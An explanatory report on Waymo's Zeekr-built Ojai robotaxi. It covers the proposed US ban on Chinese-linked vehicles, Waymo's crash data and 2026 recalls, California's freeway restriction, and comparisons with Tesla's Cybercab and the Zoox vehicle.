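| Van built in China, with American electronics | Allowed | Banned from 1 January 2027 | Banned from 1 January 2027 |
| Chinese stake that triggers the ban on a manufacturer | No fixed percentage; depends on control | More than 15% | 20%, falling to 15% in 2030 |
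| Start of software ban | Model year 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Model year 2027 |
| Start of hardware ban | Generally model year 2030 | 1 January 2030, later for some parts | 1 January 2030, later for some parts |
| End date | None | None | 15 years after enactment, with five-year extensions |

The ownership figures for December come from *Un accord bipartisan permet à la Chambre de voter sur l’interdiction* (St-Pierre, 2026). The change matters to European carmakers with Chinese shareholders but does not help the Ojai, because Zeekr is a Chinese company.

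### How far the bill has got

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill by voice vote on 22 July. Its chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, supported the bill in committee but called part of it "overly broad". According to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026), Cruz warned that it would not pass the full Senate with a strict 15% ownership limit.

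The sponsors planned to use a fast-track procedure to pass the bill in the Senate on September 24, while China's leader, Xi Jinping, was in Washington to meet President Trump, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers to seek Senate approval of permanent US ban on Chinese cars*. The procedure requires unanimous consent, so a single senator can block it. Moreno backed off because Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, intended to object, according to a source quoted in Roll Call's *Vote on Chinese car imports bill sought as Xi meets with Trump* (2026). Moreno hoped to try again the following week, but the Senate had not passed the bill by December.

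Moreno and Slotkin agreed on terms with the House sponsors, John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell of Michigan, on 2 December. Slotkin called it a deal in principle. The House China committee published its announcement the next day.

The House planned to vote on the bill under a procedure that limits debate but requires a two-thirds majority, or 290 votes if all 435 members take part. According to a Politico report cited in Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, the bill had enough support there. It would then need approval from the Senate and the president. Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America, but Moreno says the president shares the aim of keeping Chinese cars out.

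Congress has little time to pass the ban, because unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### What the newest text would mean for the Ojai

The December text covers motor vehicles "primarily designed or manufactured" in one of the four countries or by a "foreign entity of concern", according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). A foreign entity of concern is a person or company tied to one of those countries.

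Waymo could argue that the Ojai is not primarily Chinese, because its design is Swedish and its driving system is American. Measured by cost, the answer depends on the estimate for the driving equipment. A $38,000 base van is about 60% of the total if the equipment costs $25,000, but 31% if it costs $85,000, as Morgan Stanley estimates.

This argument probably fails because the van is still a vehicle that Zeekr built in Ningbo when it reaches the port. The Swedish design also helps less given the reference to foreign entities, since Geely owns the design centre.

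News reports don't establish whether the December text kept April's explicit language about electronics removed before import. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) describes the ban as applying to "covered entities" but doesn't define the term. If it excludes American importers, Waymo might escape the ban, but a gap that large would defeat the sponsors' purpose.

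#### Vans already in the country

The April text would ban imports and sales, among other things, but would not directly ban driving a vehicle already in the country. IANS and EconoTimes describe the December text similarly. Roll Call, however, reported that the Senate committee's version would also ban "operation". If the final law banned operation without exempting existing vehicles, Waymo would have to take its Ojais off the road.

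Even the April text would let the Commerce Department restrict existing vans, by writing regulations against specific uses, repairs or software updates that it considered an unacceptable threat. *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill* (Peters, Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) describes a separate defence bill that would ban connected vehicles from adversary nations on US military sites. If that ban covered the Ojai, Waymo would lose pickups on bases but not its city service.

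Vans that have arrived but don't yet have their driving equipment are at greater risk. The April text bans "manufacture" and "introduction into interstate commerce" from 1 January, without defining either term. The existing rule treats installing a driving system as manufacturing. If the department read the new law the same way, Waymo might be barred from finishing those vans in Mesa. Sending a finished van from Arizona to Denver for the first time could also count as introducing it into interstate commerce.

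Waymo could reply that its older vans are exempt, because the April text carries over exceptions from the existing rule, which exempts vehicles from model years before 2027. The department could answer that Congress set a calendar date to stop such imports.

#### Spare parts and fleets that are never sold

Waymo could keep buying most spare parts. The hardware ban in the April text covers communication equipment, some battery electronics and safety equipment such as airbags, but not ordinary doors, seats or body panels. Even the covered parts are exempt when they are for repairing vehicles from before model year 2030, so an Ojai damaged in a crash could get a replacement airbag from China.

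The ban applies to importing a vehicle, whether or not anyone later sells it, so Waymo could not avoid it by keeping the vans in its own fleet. The April text lets a company that bought vehicles for its own use sell them afterwards, so Waymo could sell its old Ojais.

#### Exceptions and penalties

American companies could still import vehicles solely for testing under the April text. This would help Waymo's engineers but not its passenger service.

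To import more vans for passengers, Waymo would need an authorization. The Commerce Department would have to find "clear and convincing evidence" that the vans posed no undue risk of data theft or remote control, and no risk to critical infrastructure, national security or the country's industrial base. Congress would then have 60 days to block the decision by passing a resolution.

Waymo's usual argument addresses only part of that test. Leaving out Zeekr's modem makes remote control less likely but doesn't show that buying thousands of Chinese vans is harmless to American industry. Volvo's authorization under the existing rule would remain valid until 2032 unless the department withdrew it, but it would not help Zeekr.

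Waymo could also ask for a binding ruling on whether the law covers the Ojai. The April text gives the department 45 days to answer. Waiting would cost less than breaking the law by mistake, because the minimum fine in both versions is $1.5 million or five times the transaction's value, whichever is higher. Zeekr was shipping about 370 vans a month earlier this year. The minimum fine for a shipment of that size would be about $70 million if the department treated it as one transaction, or $555 million if it counted each van separately.

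### Is the ban justified?

The sponsors make a security argument and an economic one. Moreno warns that a foreign government could take over a car's steering, brakes and acceleration. The Office of Senator Bernie Moreno's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) accuses China of subsidising cars so heavily that they crush local industries abroad. Stumpf reported that Chinese brands had 14.6% of the European market in September, up from 10.7% in the second quarter. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Moolenaar argued that Congress should not wait until the same thing happened in America.

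The proposed ban has support from carmakers and unions. General Motors praised the bill after the committee vote, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026) lists the United Auto Workers, the Teamsters and a parts suppliers' association among the bill's backers, but notes that several carmakers wanted to work on the details. The car dealers' trade association, NADA (2026), also supports the bill's goals but wants to avoid unintended harm to dealers and jobs.

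Both arguments are weaker for the Ojai than for a Chinese car sold to families. Waymo supplies the Ojai's communication equipment, so the main remaining security worry is hostile code in parts such as the brakes. The tariff on each van is higher than the van's price, which should cancel out a large subsidy. 5,000 vans would be about 0.03% of the roughly 16 million new vehicles Americans buy in a typical year.

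The sponsors still have a fair point about where Waymo's money goes. If Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 robotaxis, a Chinese factory could build thousands more vehicles that a plant in Georgia or Michigan might have built. That is a reason to protect American jobs, but it doesn't show that the van is dangerous.

Critics mostly object to the bill's effect on other companies. Cruz said its battery provisions would force carmakers to use General Motors batteries that cost about $5,000 more per vehicle. Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, proposed aligning the bill's definition of hardware with the existing rule, but the committee rejected the change 19 to 9. Moreno replied that the industry had until 2030 to adjust, and later said the danger of someone remotely setting batteries on fire was too great.

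The ownership limit could also apply to Mercedes-Benz, which is nearly 20% Chinese-owned. Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed out that Mercedes employs 5,800 people at its Alabama plant. Moreno insisted that nobody would ever ban the brand. The December compromise seems to give Mercedes until 2030, but after that it would need an exception or a smaller Chinese stake.

Reason also found little evidence of a Chinese state campaign to spy through cars and concluded that the bill was mainly protectionist. The lack of evidence is a useful check on the sponsors' rhetoric, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the existing rule is also meant to prevent spying before it starts. The charge of protectionism has some force, because the sponsors talk about jobs as much as spying.

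Waymo has not publicly opposed the bill. A spokesperson told Axios in September that the company supports "the broader aims of the industry and the bill's authors" and intends to comply with the protections in both chambers' bills. Waymo could comply by applying for an authorization or by no longer importing the van, so its intention to comply doesn't mean the Ojai would be legal.

### What could Waymo do if imports end?

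Waymo's easiest option is to use the vans it already has. Analysts expected it to have imported 5,000 by the end of 2026. If about 1,000 were in service by then, Waymo could put the other 4,000 on the road at a rate of 333 a month throughout 2027. At about $86,500 each after duty, those 4,000 would have cost roughly $346 million, so Waymo has a lot to lose if the law stops it from finishing them.

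Waymo has little time to add to that stock. The April text has no exception for vehicles already at sea, and a ship needs roughly two weeks or more to cross the Pacific. If the final law has no exception either, vans that leave Ningbo after mid-December may arrive too late. Waymo could protect its existing stock by installing driving equipment in as many vans as possible before January, though it can't finish thousands in a few weeks.

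Waymo could also avoid American tariffs by sending future Zeekr vans overseas, such as to its planned service in Munich. But Waymo installs its equipment in Arizona, so it would need a second workshop abroad or permission to bring vans through the United States. A few new foreign cities also couldn't quickly use as many vehicles as Waymo's American network.

Another company, such as Waymo's partner Magna, could build the van in North America. The April text might have allowed this, because the builder would not be Chinese and the design came from Sweden. The December text probably would not, because a Geely company designed the van. Waymo would also have to pay for a new production line.

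That leaves a different vehicle, most likely the Georgia-built Hyundai Ioniq 5, which probably won't be open to all riders before mid-2027. Waymo could use its stock of Ojais until then, if the final law lets it finish the vans and put them into service.

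## How safe is the Ojai, and what do the recalls of 2026 show?

The Ojai is probably safer than an average human driver in ordinary city traffic, but almost all the evidence comes from Waymo's Jaguars, which use the older fifth-generation Driver. The recalls of 2026 concern rarer situations, such as flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. In these situations, Waymo's cars repeated some dangerous mistakes even after Waymo installed software meant to prevent them. Three of the year's recalls covered the Ojai's driving system as well as the Jaguar's.

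### Waymo's crash record

By March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to a company comparison reported by EVWire, they had 94% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 82% fewer that injured anyone.

Waymo also estimates that its cars avoided 45 crashes with serious injuries, 306 in which airbags deployed and 707 with any injury. Dividing each number by the percentage reduction gives the number of crashes Waymo expected from human drivers, and subtracting the avoided crashes from that gives roughly the number its own cars had.

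| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 48 | about 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployment | about 373 | about 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any injury | about 862 | about 155 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals in the last column include the uncertainty in Waymo's crash counts but not in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Even so, chance can't explain differences of this size. Human drivers in the comparison had an injury-causing crash about every 255,000 miles, and Waymo's cars had one about every 1.4 million miles.

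The serious-injury figure is the least precise because it depends on about three crashes. Hawkins earlier reported in The Verge that the reduction was 92% at 170 million miles, which also works out to about three. So the improvement from 92% to 94% probably means that Waymo drove another 50 million miles without a fourth such crash, not that its software got better. By September, the company put the reduction at 95% (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Deaths are still too rare to compare, because at the national rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would average fewer than three in 220 million.

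#### How good is the comparison?

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, describes Waymo's method and covers its first 56.7 million rider-only miles. The study calculates human crash rates from state mileage figures and police crash reports. Human drivers often don't report minor collisions to the police, so comparing crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags is fairer than comparing all crashes.

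The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached the same broad conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, but it also described a weakness in the public data. Companies must report crashes of self-driving cars to the federal government, but not how far those cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and its competitors do not. Outsiders can therefore look up Waymo's crashes in a federal database but have to rely on the company for its mileage. Hawkins reported that some safety advocates considered Waymo's data incomplete.

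Empty cars also complicate the comparison. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, but Waymo drove nearly half of its recent miles in California without a rider. This lowers the number of injuries even if the driving is no safer. Airbag crashes depend much less on whether anyone is in the car, and they also fell by 82%, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

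Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, which is a more serious limit for judging the recalls. It doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways, where most of the problems in 2026 occurred.

### Why the Jaguars' record is only indirect evidence

The figures through March include at most two months of driverless Ojai trips, because those trips began in February. Nearly all the other data comes from the Jaguars.

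The Jaguars' record is still some evidence of the Ojai's safety, because Waymo trains its software on data from the whole fleet and the Ojai should benefit from what the Jaguars have encountered. But the Ojai has fewer cameras, and its brakes, shape and weight are different. Injuries also depend on how well a vehicle protects people in a crash, and the Jaguars' record can't show how well the Ojai does that. The Ojai has no pillar between its front and rear doors, so other parts of its structure have to provide the strength to withstand a side impact.

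A crash rate for the Ojai alone would settle much of this, and Waymo may already have enough data to calculate one. Its November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles across both generations of the Driver, 617 more than its June recall, which covered only fifth-generation vehicles. If the number of Jaguars hadn't changed, Waymo had about 600 Ojais by then. If that fleet grew steadily from 100 in June and each van drove the California average of about 63,000 miles a year, the Ojais would have driven roughly 10 million miles with the public by early December.

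Over 10 million miles, human drivers would average about 39 injury-causing crashes, while the Ojai would have about seven if it matched Waymo's existing record. That difference is large enough to tell a good system from a mediocre one. The distance is too short to judge serious-injury crashes, however. Human drivers would average about two, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of having none, so a clean record for the van would prove little.

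Waymo's headline comparison covers the Waymo Driver as a whole, with no separate result for the Ojai. Ojai crashes can be counted from the federal crash reports, but calculating a crash rate also requires the van's mileage, which Waymo hasn't released.

### The recalls, one by one

A recall is a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it doesn't have to ask customers to bring them in, and it can usually correct a defect by updating the software or restricting where the cars drive. It reports recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency in charge of vehicle safety.

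| Filed | What the cars did wrong | Driver generation | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | Fifth | 3,067 | New software |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater on faster roads | Fifth and sixth | 3,791 | Limits on where and when they drive; Waymo still owed a final remedy when it filed |
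| June 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Fifth | 3,871 | New software by 29 June |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | Fifth and sixth | 4,488 | No freeway driving; no final remedy by 30 November |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for hand signals | Fifth and sixth | 4,488 | New software by 6 November |

#### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, TTNews reported. The speed limit was 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). So the sensors had worked at least in part, and the mistake was in how the software responded.

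Waymo responded that day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall, and Waymo filed the report on 6 May. The restrictions were only interim, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report once it could describe the final remedy.

This recall matters for the Ojai because it covered the sixth-generation Driver. Waymo recalled every vehicle capable of driverless operation because they all shared the defect, so the recall doesn't show that an Ojai drove into the water. The filing doesn't identify the model involved in San Antonio.

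This interim remedy works only if Waymo correctly predicts where the water will be. Waymo still had to suspend service in several cities in May because of floodwater, and its cars got stuck in flooded streets in San Francisco in November. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, so the San Francisco cars didn't necessarily have the same fault, but Waymo clearly had not solved the general problem of driving on flooded roads.

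#### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway problems also began in April, when one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on the 11th and five more did so on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

The restriction didn't prevent a larger incident in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's safety committee met the next day, nine days before the Ojai announcement, and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that the new restriction was voluntary and that it had informed state and federal regulators.

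These 13 incidents led to the June recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible failures. The software either didn't recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, it could detect the cones and still steer the car between them because it rated that as safer.

NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which acknowledged the recall on 17 June, listed the remedy as still under development. Waymo's amended report of 2 July shows that the company had begun installing new software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help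 a car that had entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, although the pause in California lasted into late July.

The June recall left out the Ojai because its sixth-generation Driver wasn't yet driving on freeways by itself. According to the federal filing, Waymo recalled only the vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* said that the van should not be affected because it used the newer system, which is correct but could wrongly suggest that the system had proved able to handle construction zones.

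The freeway suspension therefore made little practical difference to the first Ojai riders.

### Why California took Waymo off the freeways

The June software did not end the problem. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11.

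The three cars on 9 November entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were carrying out a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that police cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. Officers do this to clear debris or a crash farther ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

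California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. The legal ground was that driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that cars had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers and equipment were present, after the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents of 18 May.

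The order restricts both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so Waymo can't keep driverless cars on the freeways by calling the trips tests. The DMV left the rest of the permits in force, so the city service could continue. The restriction seems proportionate, since the incidents the DMV listed all happened on freeways.

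Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country. The company said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Before the pause, it had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

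#### Were Ojais involved?

The reports on the Highway 101 and Interstate 280 incidents don't identify the car models involved. If the number of Jaguars hadn't changed since June, they made up about 86% of the recalled fleet, so most of the cars in these incidents were probably Jaguars.

Waymo's recall for closed freeway lanes nevertheless covered both generations. This suggests that by November some Ojais could drive on freeways without a human, or that Waymo expected them to soon and knew their software had the same weakness. Either way, the Ojai's absence from the June recall is no longer much evidence in its favour.

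#### Did the June fix work at all?

Waymo listed 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These totals are a poor measure of progress because the company had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period. The two recalls may also define an incident differently. The fix could have made each mile safer while more driving kept the total up.

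The rate per mile had improved, but the DMV was more concerned that cars were still driving into places where people were working.

#### Where the order stands

The restriction has no fixed end date and will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a permanent remedy, so the restriction was almost certainly still in force in early December.

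Waymo filed its other November recall on the same day. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer directing traffic by hand, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember the officer's instruction to wait. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

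California's updated rules also let local emergency officials keep driverless cars out of danger by declaring a temporary zone that the cars must leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. This should work well for a large fire or a flooded neighbourhood, but it is less useful for a traffic break, which moves along the road and may be over before anyone has drawn the zone on a map.

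### The same software in thousands of cars

When a carmaker recalls a mechanical part, often only some of the recalled vehicles have the defect. In its May and June filings, Waymo reported the defect in 100% of them. Every recalled car ran software that could make the same mistake, which helps explain how seven of them drove through the cones on one day. But one good update can also correct them all within days.

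#### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after media reports that one of its cars had driven around a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only the fifth-generation Driver.

The December recall concerned cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then moved again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already installed new software by then, and said the fix was fully deployed by 17 November 2025.

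But the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, says it is examining incidents in Austin, including ones on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" (an investigation into whether a recall has worked) covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

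In both the school-bus and construction-zone recalls, Waymo updated every affected car and the behaviour came back. Quick software updates help only if they fix the problem. The query doesn't establish that the Ojai passes school buses illegally, but riders in either vehicle have reason to want to know whether it does.

#### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. NHTSA recorded that other children and a crossing guard were nearby and that the car used the fifth-generation Driver with no safety operator on board. Both federal agencies opened investigations, and Claims Journal still listed them in late November.

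No sensor on the car could see through the SUV, so it is more useful to ask whether the car should have been going more slowly. On a dry road, a car needs about 9 metres to brake to a stop from 25 miles per hour, and about 3 metres from 15. The software has to choose a cautious speed near a school. If Waymo changes how it makes that choice in the Jaguar, it can presumably do the same in the Ojai.

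#### The San Francisco power outage

A power failure on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across parts of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came too slowly.

The cars hesitated out of caution, which would have caused little trouble if only one had done so. Some human drivers would have approached the same dark junction too boldly and others too timidly, but they wouldn't all have waited for the same support team. The Ojai uses that team too, so its newer sensors wouldn't have prevented this kind of delay.

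### How can the cars be safe and still break the rules?

Waymo's software doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, and it constantly monitors every direction, which should prevent many of the crashes that hurt people on ordinary streets. Those advantages don't help it determine how to respond to an unusual row of cones. Because the injury rate is an average over millions of miles, nearly all of them uneventful, it can stay low even if the software handles such rare situations badly.

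The 13 construction-zone incidents show how little such events affect the average. Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week, so it covered roughly 22 million miles in those 38 days, or 1.7 million for each incident. Suppose every one of them had injured somebody. Waymo's rate of injury-causing crashes would have risen from 0.7 per million miles to about 1.3, which is still only a third of the human rate of 3.9. (This is only an illustration, since the human rate covers surface streets.)

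Waymo can truthfully publish excellent crash figures in the same year that a regulator calls its freeway driving an imminent hazard, because the figures count only past harm. Recalls and permit restrictions are meant to prevent future harm. If regulators waited for the injury rate to rise, they would act only after a Waymo had hit someone, such as a construction worker.

A single night could also do serious harm without changing the average much. Road workers have little protection from a car travelling at freeway speed, and several Waymos may follow one another into the same closure. Three more crashes with serious injuries would have doubled Waymo's total from about three to six, but the published reduction would have fallen only from 94% to about 88%.

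Hogan attributes the recurring trouble to the social side of driving. People look at each other's faces, wave one another through and work out who goes first when the traffic lights fail. An officer holding back six lanes of traffic makes up a temporary rule, and most drivers understand it even if they have never seen a traffic break. Hogan expects Waymo to learn these situations one at a time, "recall by recall".

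This explains the hand signals and the traffic break well. It doesn't excuse the school bus failures, because stopping for flashing red lights is a written rule that every learner driver has to know. It also doesn't fully explain the Phoenix closures, which road authorities had planned and marked with signs. In both cases Waymo had clear rules, but its software didn't apply them consistently.

Human drivers break these rules too. They illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year in the United States, by the usual estimates. Waymo's cars may do so less often per mile, but there is no good benchmark for how often human drivers do it, or how often they drive into closed freeway lanes.

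## How does the Ojai compare with Tesla's Cybercab and the Zoox vehicle?

The Ojai is the most conventional of the three vehicles and the only one that comes from China. Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's carriage-like robotaxi have no steering wheel, and both companies build them in the United States. The Ojai has the strongest legal position for now, because Zoox can deploy no more than 2,500 vehicles a year and federal regulators are examining whether the Cybercab meets safety standards.

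### What "purpose-built" means

A purpose-built robotaxi is a vehicle designed from the start to carry passengers without a human driver. Companies and journalists use the term more loosely, partly because it combines two independent design decisions: building the vehicle for ride-hailing instead of private owners, and leaving out the driver's seat and controls.

Waymo and Zeekr designed the Ojai's cabin for passengers but kept the layout of an ordinary car, with working driver's controls. The driver's seat, one of five in the van, therefore stays empty on every driverless trip.

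The Zoox vehicle has two rows of seats facing each other and no driver's seat (Maxwell, 2026, *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*). It can travel in either direction without turning around, which should be useful in a dead-end street or a crowded hotel driveway. All four seats are for passengers, but the two that face backwards may not suit people who get carsick.

The Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. The lack of controls fits Potter's description of it as purpose-built in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, but in November Tesla also offered the car to private buyers. Most ride-hailing trips carry one or two people, so two seats are usually enough, but a family of three would need two Cybercabs or a different car.

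### Why the missing controls matter in law

In the US, each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes. The government does not approve a new model before it goes on sale. NHTSA can check whether certified vehicles meet the standards, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

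NHTSA wrote many federal safety standards when every car had a driver. Standard 135 requires a foot control for the main brakes. Others cover mirrors and how turn signals switch off as the steering wheel turns back (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Waymo avoids the problem of meeting these standards without driver's controls by keeping the controls in the Ojai. Zoox asked for an exemption, while Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets the standards without one.

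#### Zoox asked for an exemption

On 29 July 2026 NHTSA cleared Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years. Roy (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* that the agency considered the vehicle as safe as one that met the waived standards. Zoox may not sell the vehicle to the public and must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. NHTSA can change the conditions depending on how the vehicles behave.

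This judgement mainly concerned equipment such as brakes. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Roy that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would work properly.

Until then, Zoox lacked clearance to charge for rides, though an August 2025 exemption let it demonstrate the vehicle on public roads, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Zoox's rides were therefore free for a legal reason, as Waymo's were in California, but Zoox was waiting for federal permission.

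The annual limit helps explain why Waymo kept the steering wheel. Between January and early August 2026, Zeekr shipped more of the vans to the United States than an exemption like Zoox's would have allowed in a full year.

#### Tesla certified the Cybercab itself

NHTSA began auditing the Cybercab's certification on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla started commercial service with the car in Austin, Texas. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency put the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and said it would consider how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards were "inapplicable" to the car. In *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, Stan (2026) contrasted Tesla with Zoox, which had petitioned the agency and received approval.

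A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. The agency asked about the foot brake and whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla fitted a brake pedal for certification and then removed it, the company may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. Rivers reported that Tesla had answered after getting an extension to 30 October, but had marked the entire reply confidential.

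Tesla may have a reasonable argument about some of the standards. For example, a rule about turn signals that respond to the steering wheel has no obvious meaning in a car without one. The brake rule is harder to argue against because it plainly requires a foot control. NHTSA's audit is not a finding that Tesla broke the law, and the agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

This could end as it did for Zoox, which certified its vehicle itself in 2022. NHTSA investigated, then closed the investigation in August 2025 when it granted the demonstration exemption. A similar settlement would be a much bigger problem for Tesla because it would limit the company to 2,500 Cybercabs a year. If NHTSA set the same terms as for Zoox, Tesla also could not sell any of them to private buyers.

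#### Could the limit change?

Federal law sets the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, so Congress would have to raise it. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, proposed raising it to 90,000, but Zoox received its exemption in July under the 2,500 limit.

NHTSA can make the limit matter less by rewriting the standards so that fewer vehicles need exemptions. Xinhua reported that the agency had begun work on eight changes by September, including changes to the rules on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. According to the Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), the brake pedal requirement could be dropped next.

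That September, NHTSA said its existing standards would stay in force until it had finished revising them. Popa (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in July, in *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story*, that a federal rule change had cleared the way for robotaxis without steering wheels.

New standards would help Tesla and Zoox most, but Waymo could also benefit by replacing the driver's seat in future Ojais with a fifth passenger seat, which a spokesperson has suggested it might do one day.

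### Where the vehicles carry passengers

Zoox announced on 5 August that it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas the following week, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Herger (2026) described a paid trip with no employee on board in *Zoox Ride in Las Vegas from Aria to Wynn on 09/05/2026*. The service then ran only between a few fixed stops at resorts, and the app often showed no vehicle available, which could mean strong demand or a very small fleet.

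Zoox's Las Vegas service expanded to the city's airport in early September, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026), and later to downtown and the Arts District. On 16 November, Zoox's vehicles became available there through the Uber app. Customers can't request a Zoox specifically, but Uber may match them with one when they order an ordinary ride, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026).

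In San Francisco, Zoox's rides are still free and limited to people it admits from a waiting list. Zoox added eight neighbourhoods in early December but gave no date for opening to everyone, Maxwell reported. It planned to start in Austin and Miami with employees and their families and friends, according to Insurance Journal's *Zoox to Widen Robotaxi Footprint With San Francisco, Vegas Expansion* (2026). It plans to begin the same way in Los Angeles this year and to offer commercial rides there in 2027.

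Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September and has since expanded to Dallas. Local reports gave 10 December as the Miami start date, and Tesla named Las Vegas and Arizona as next, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

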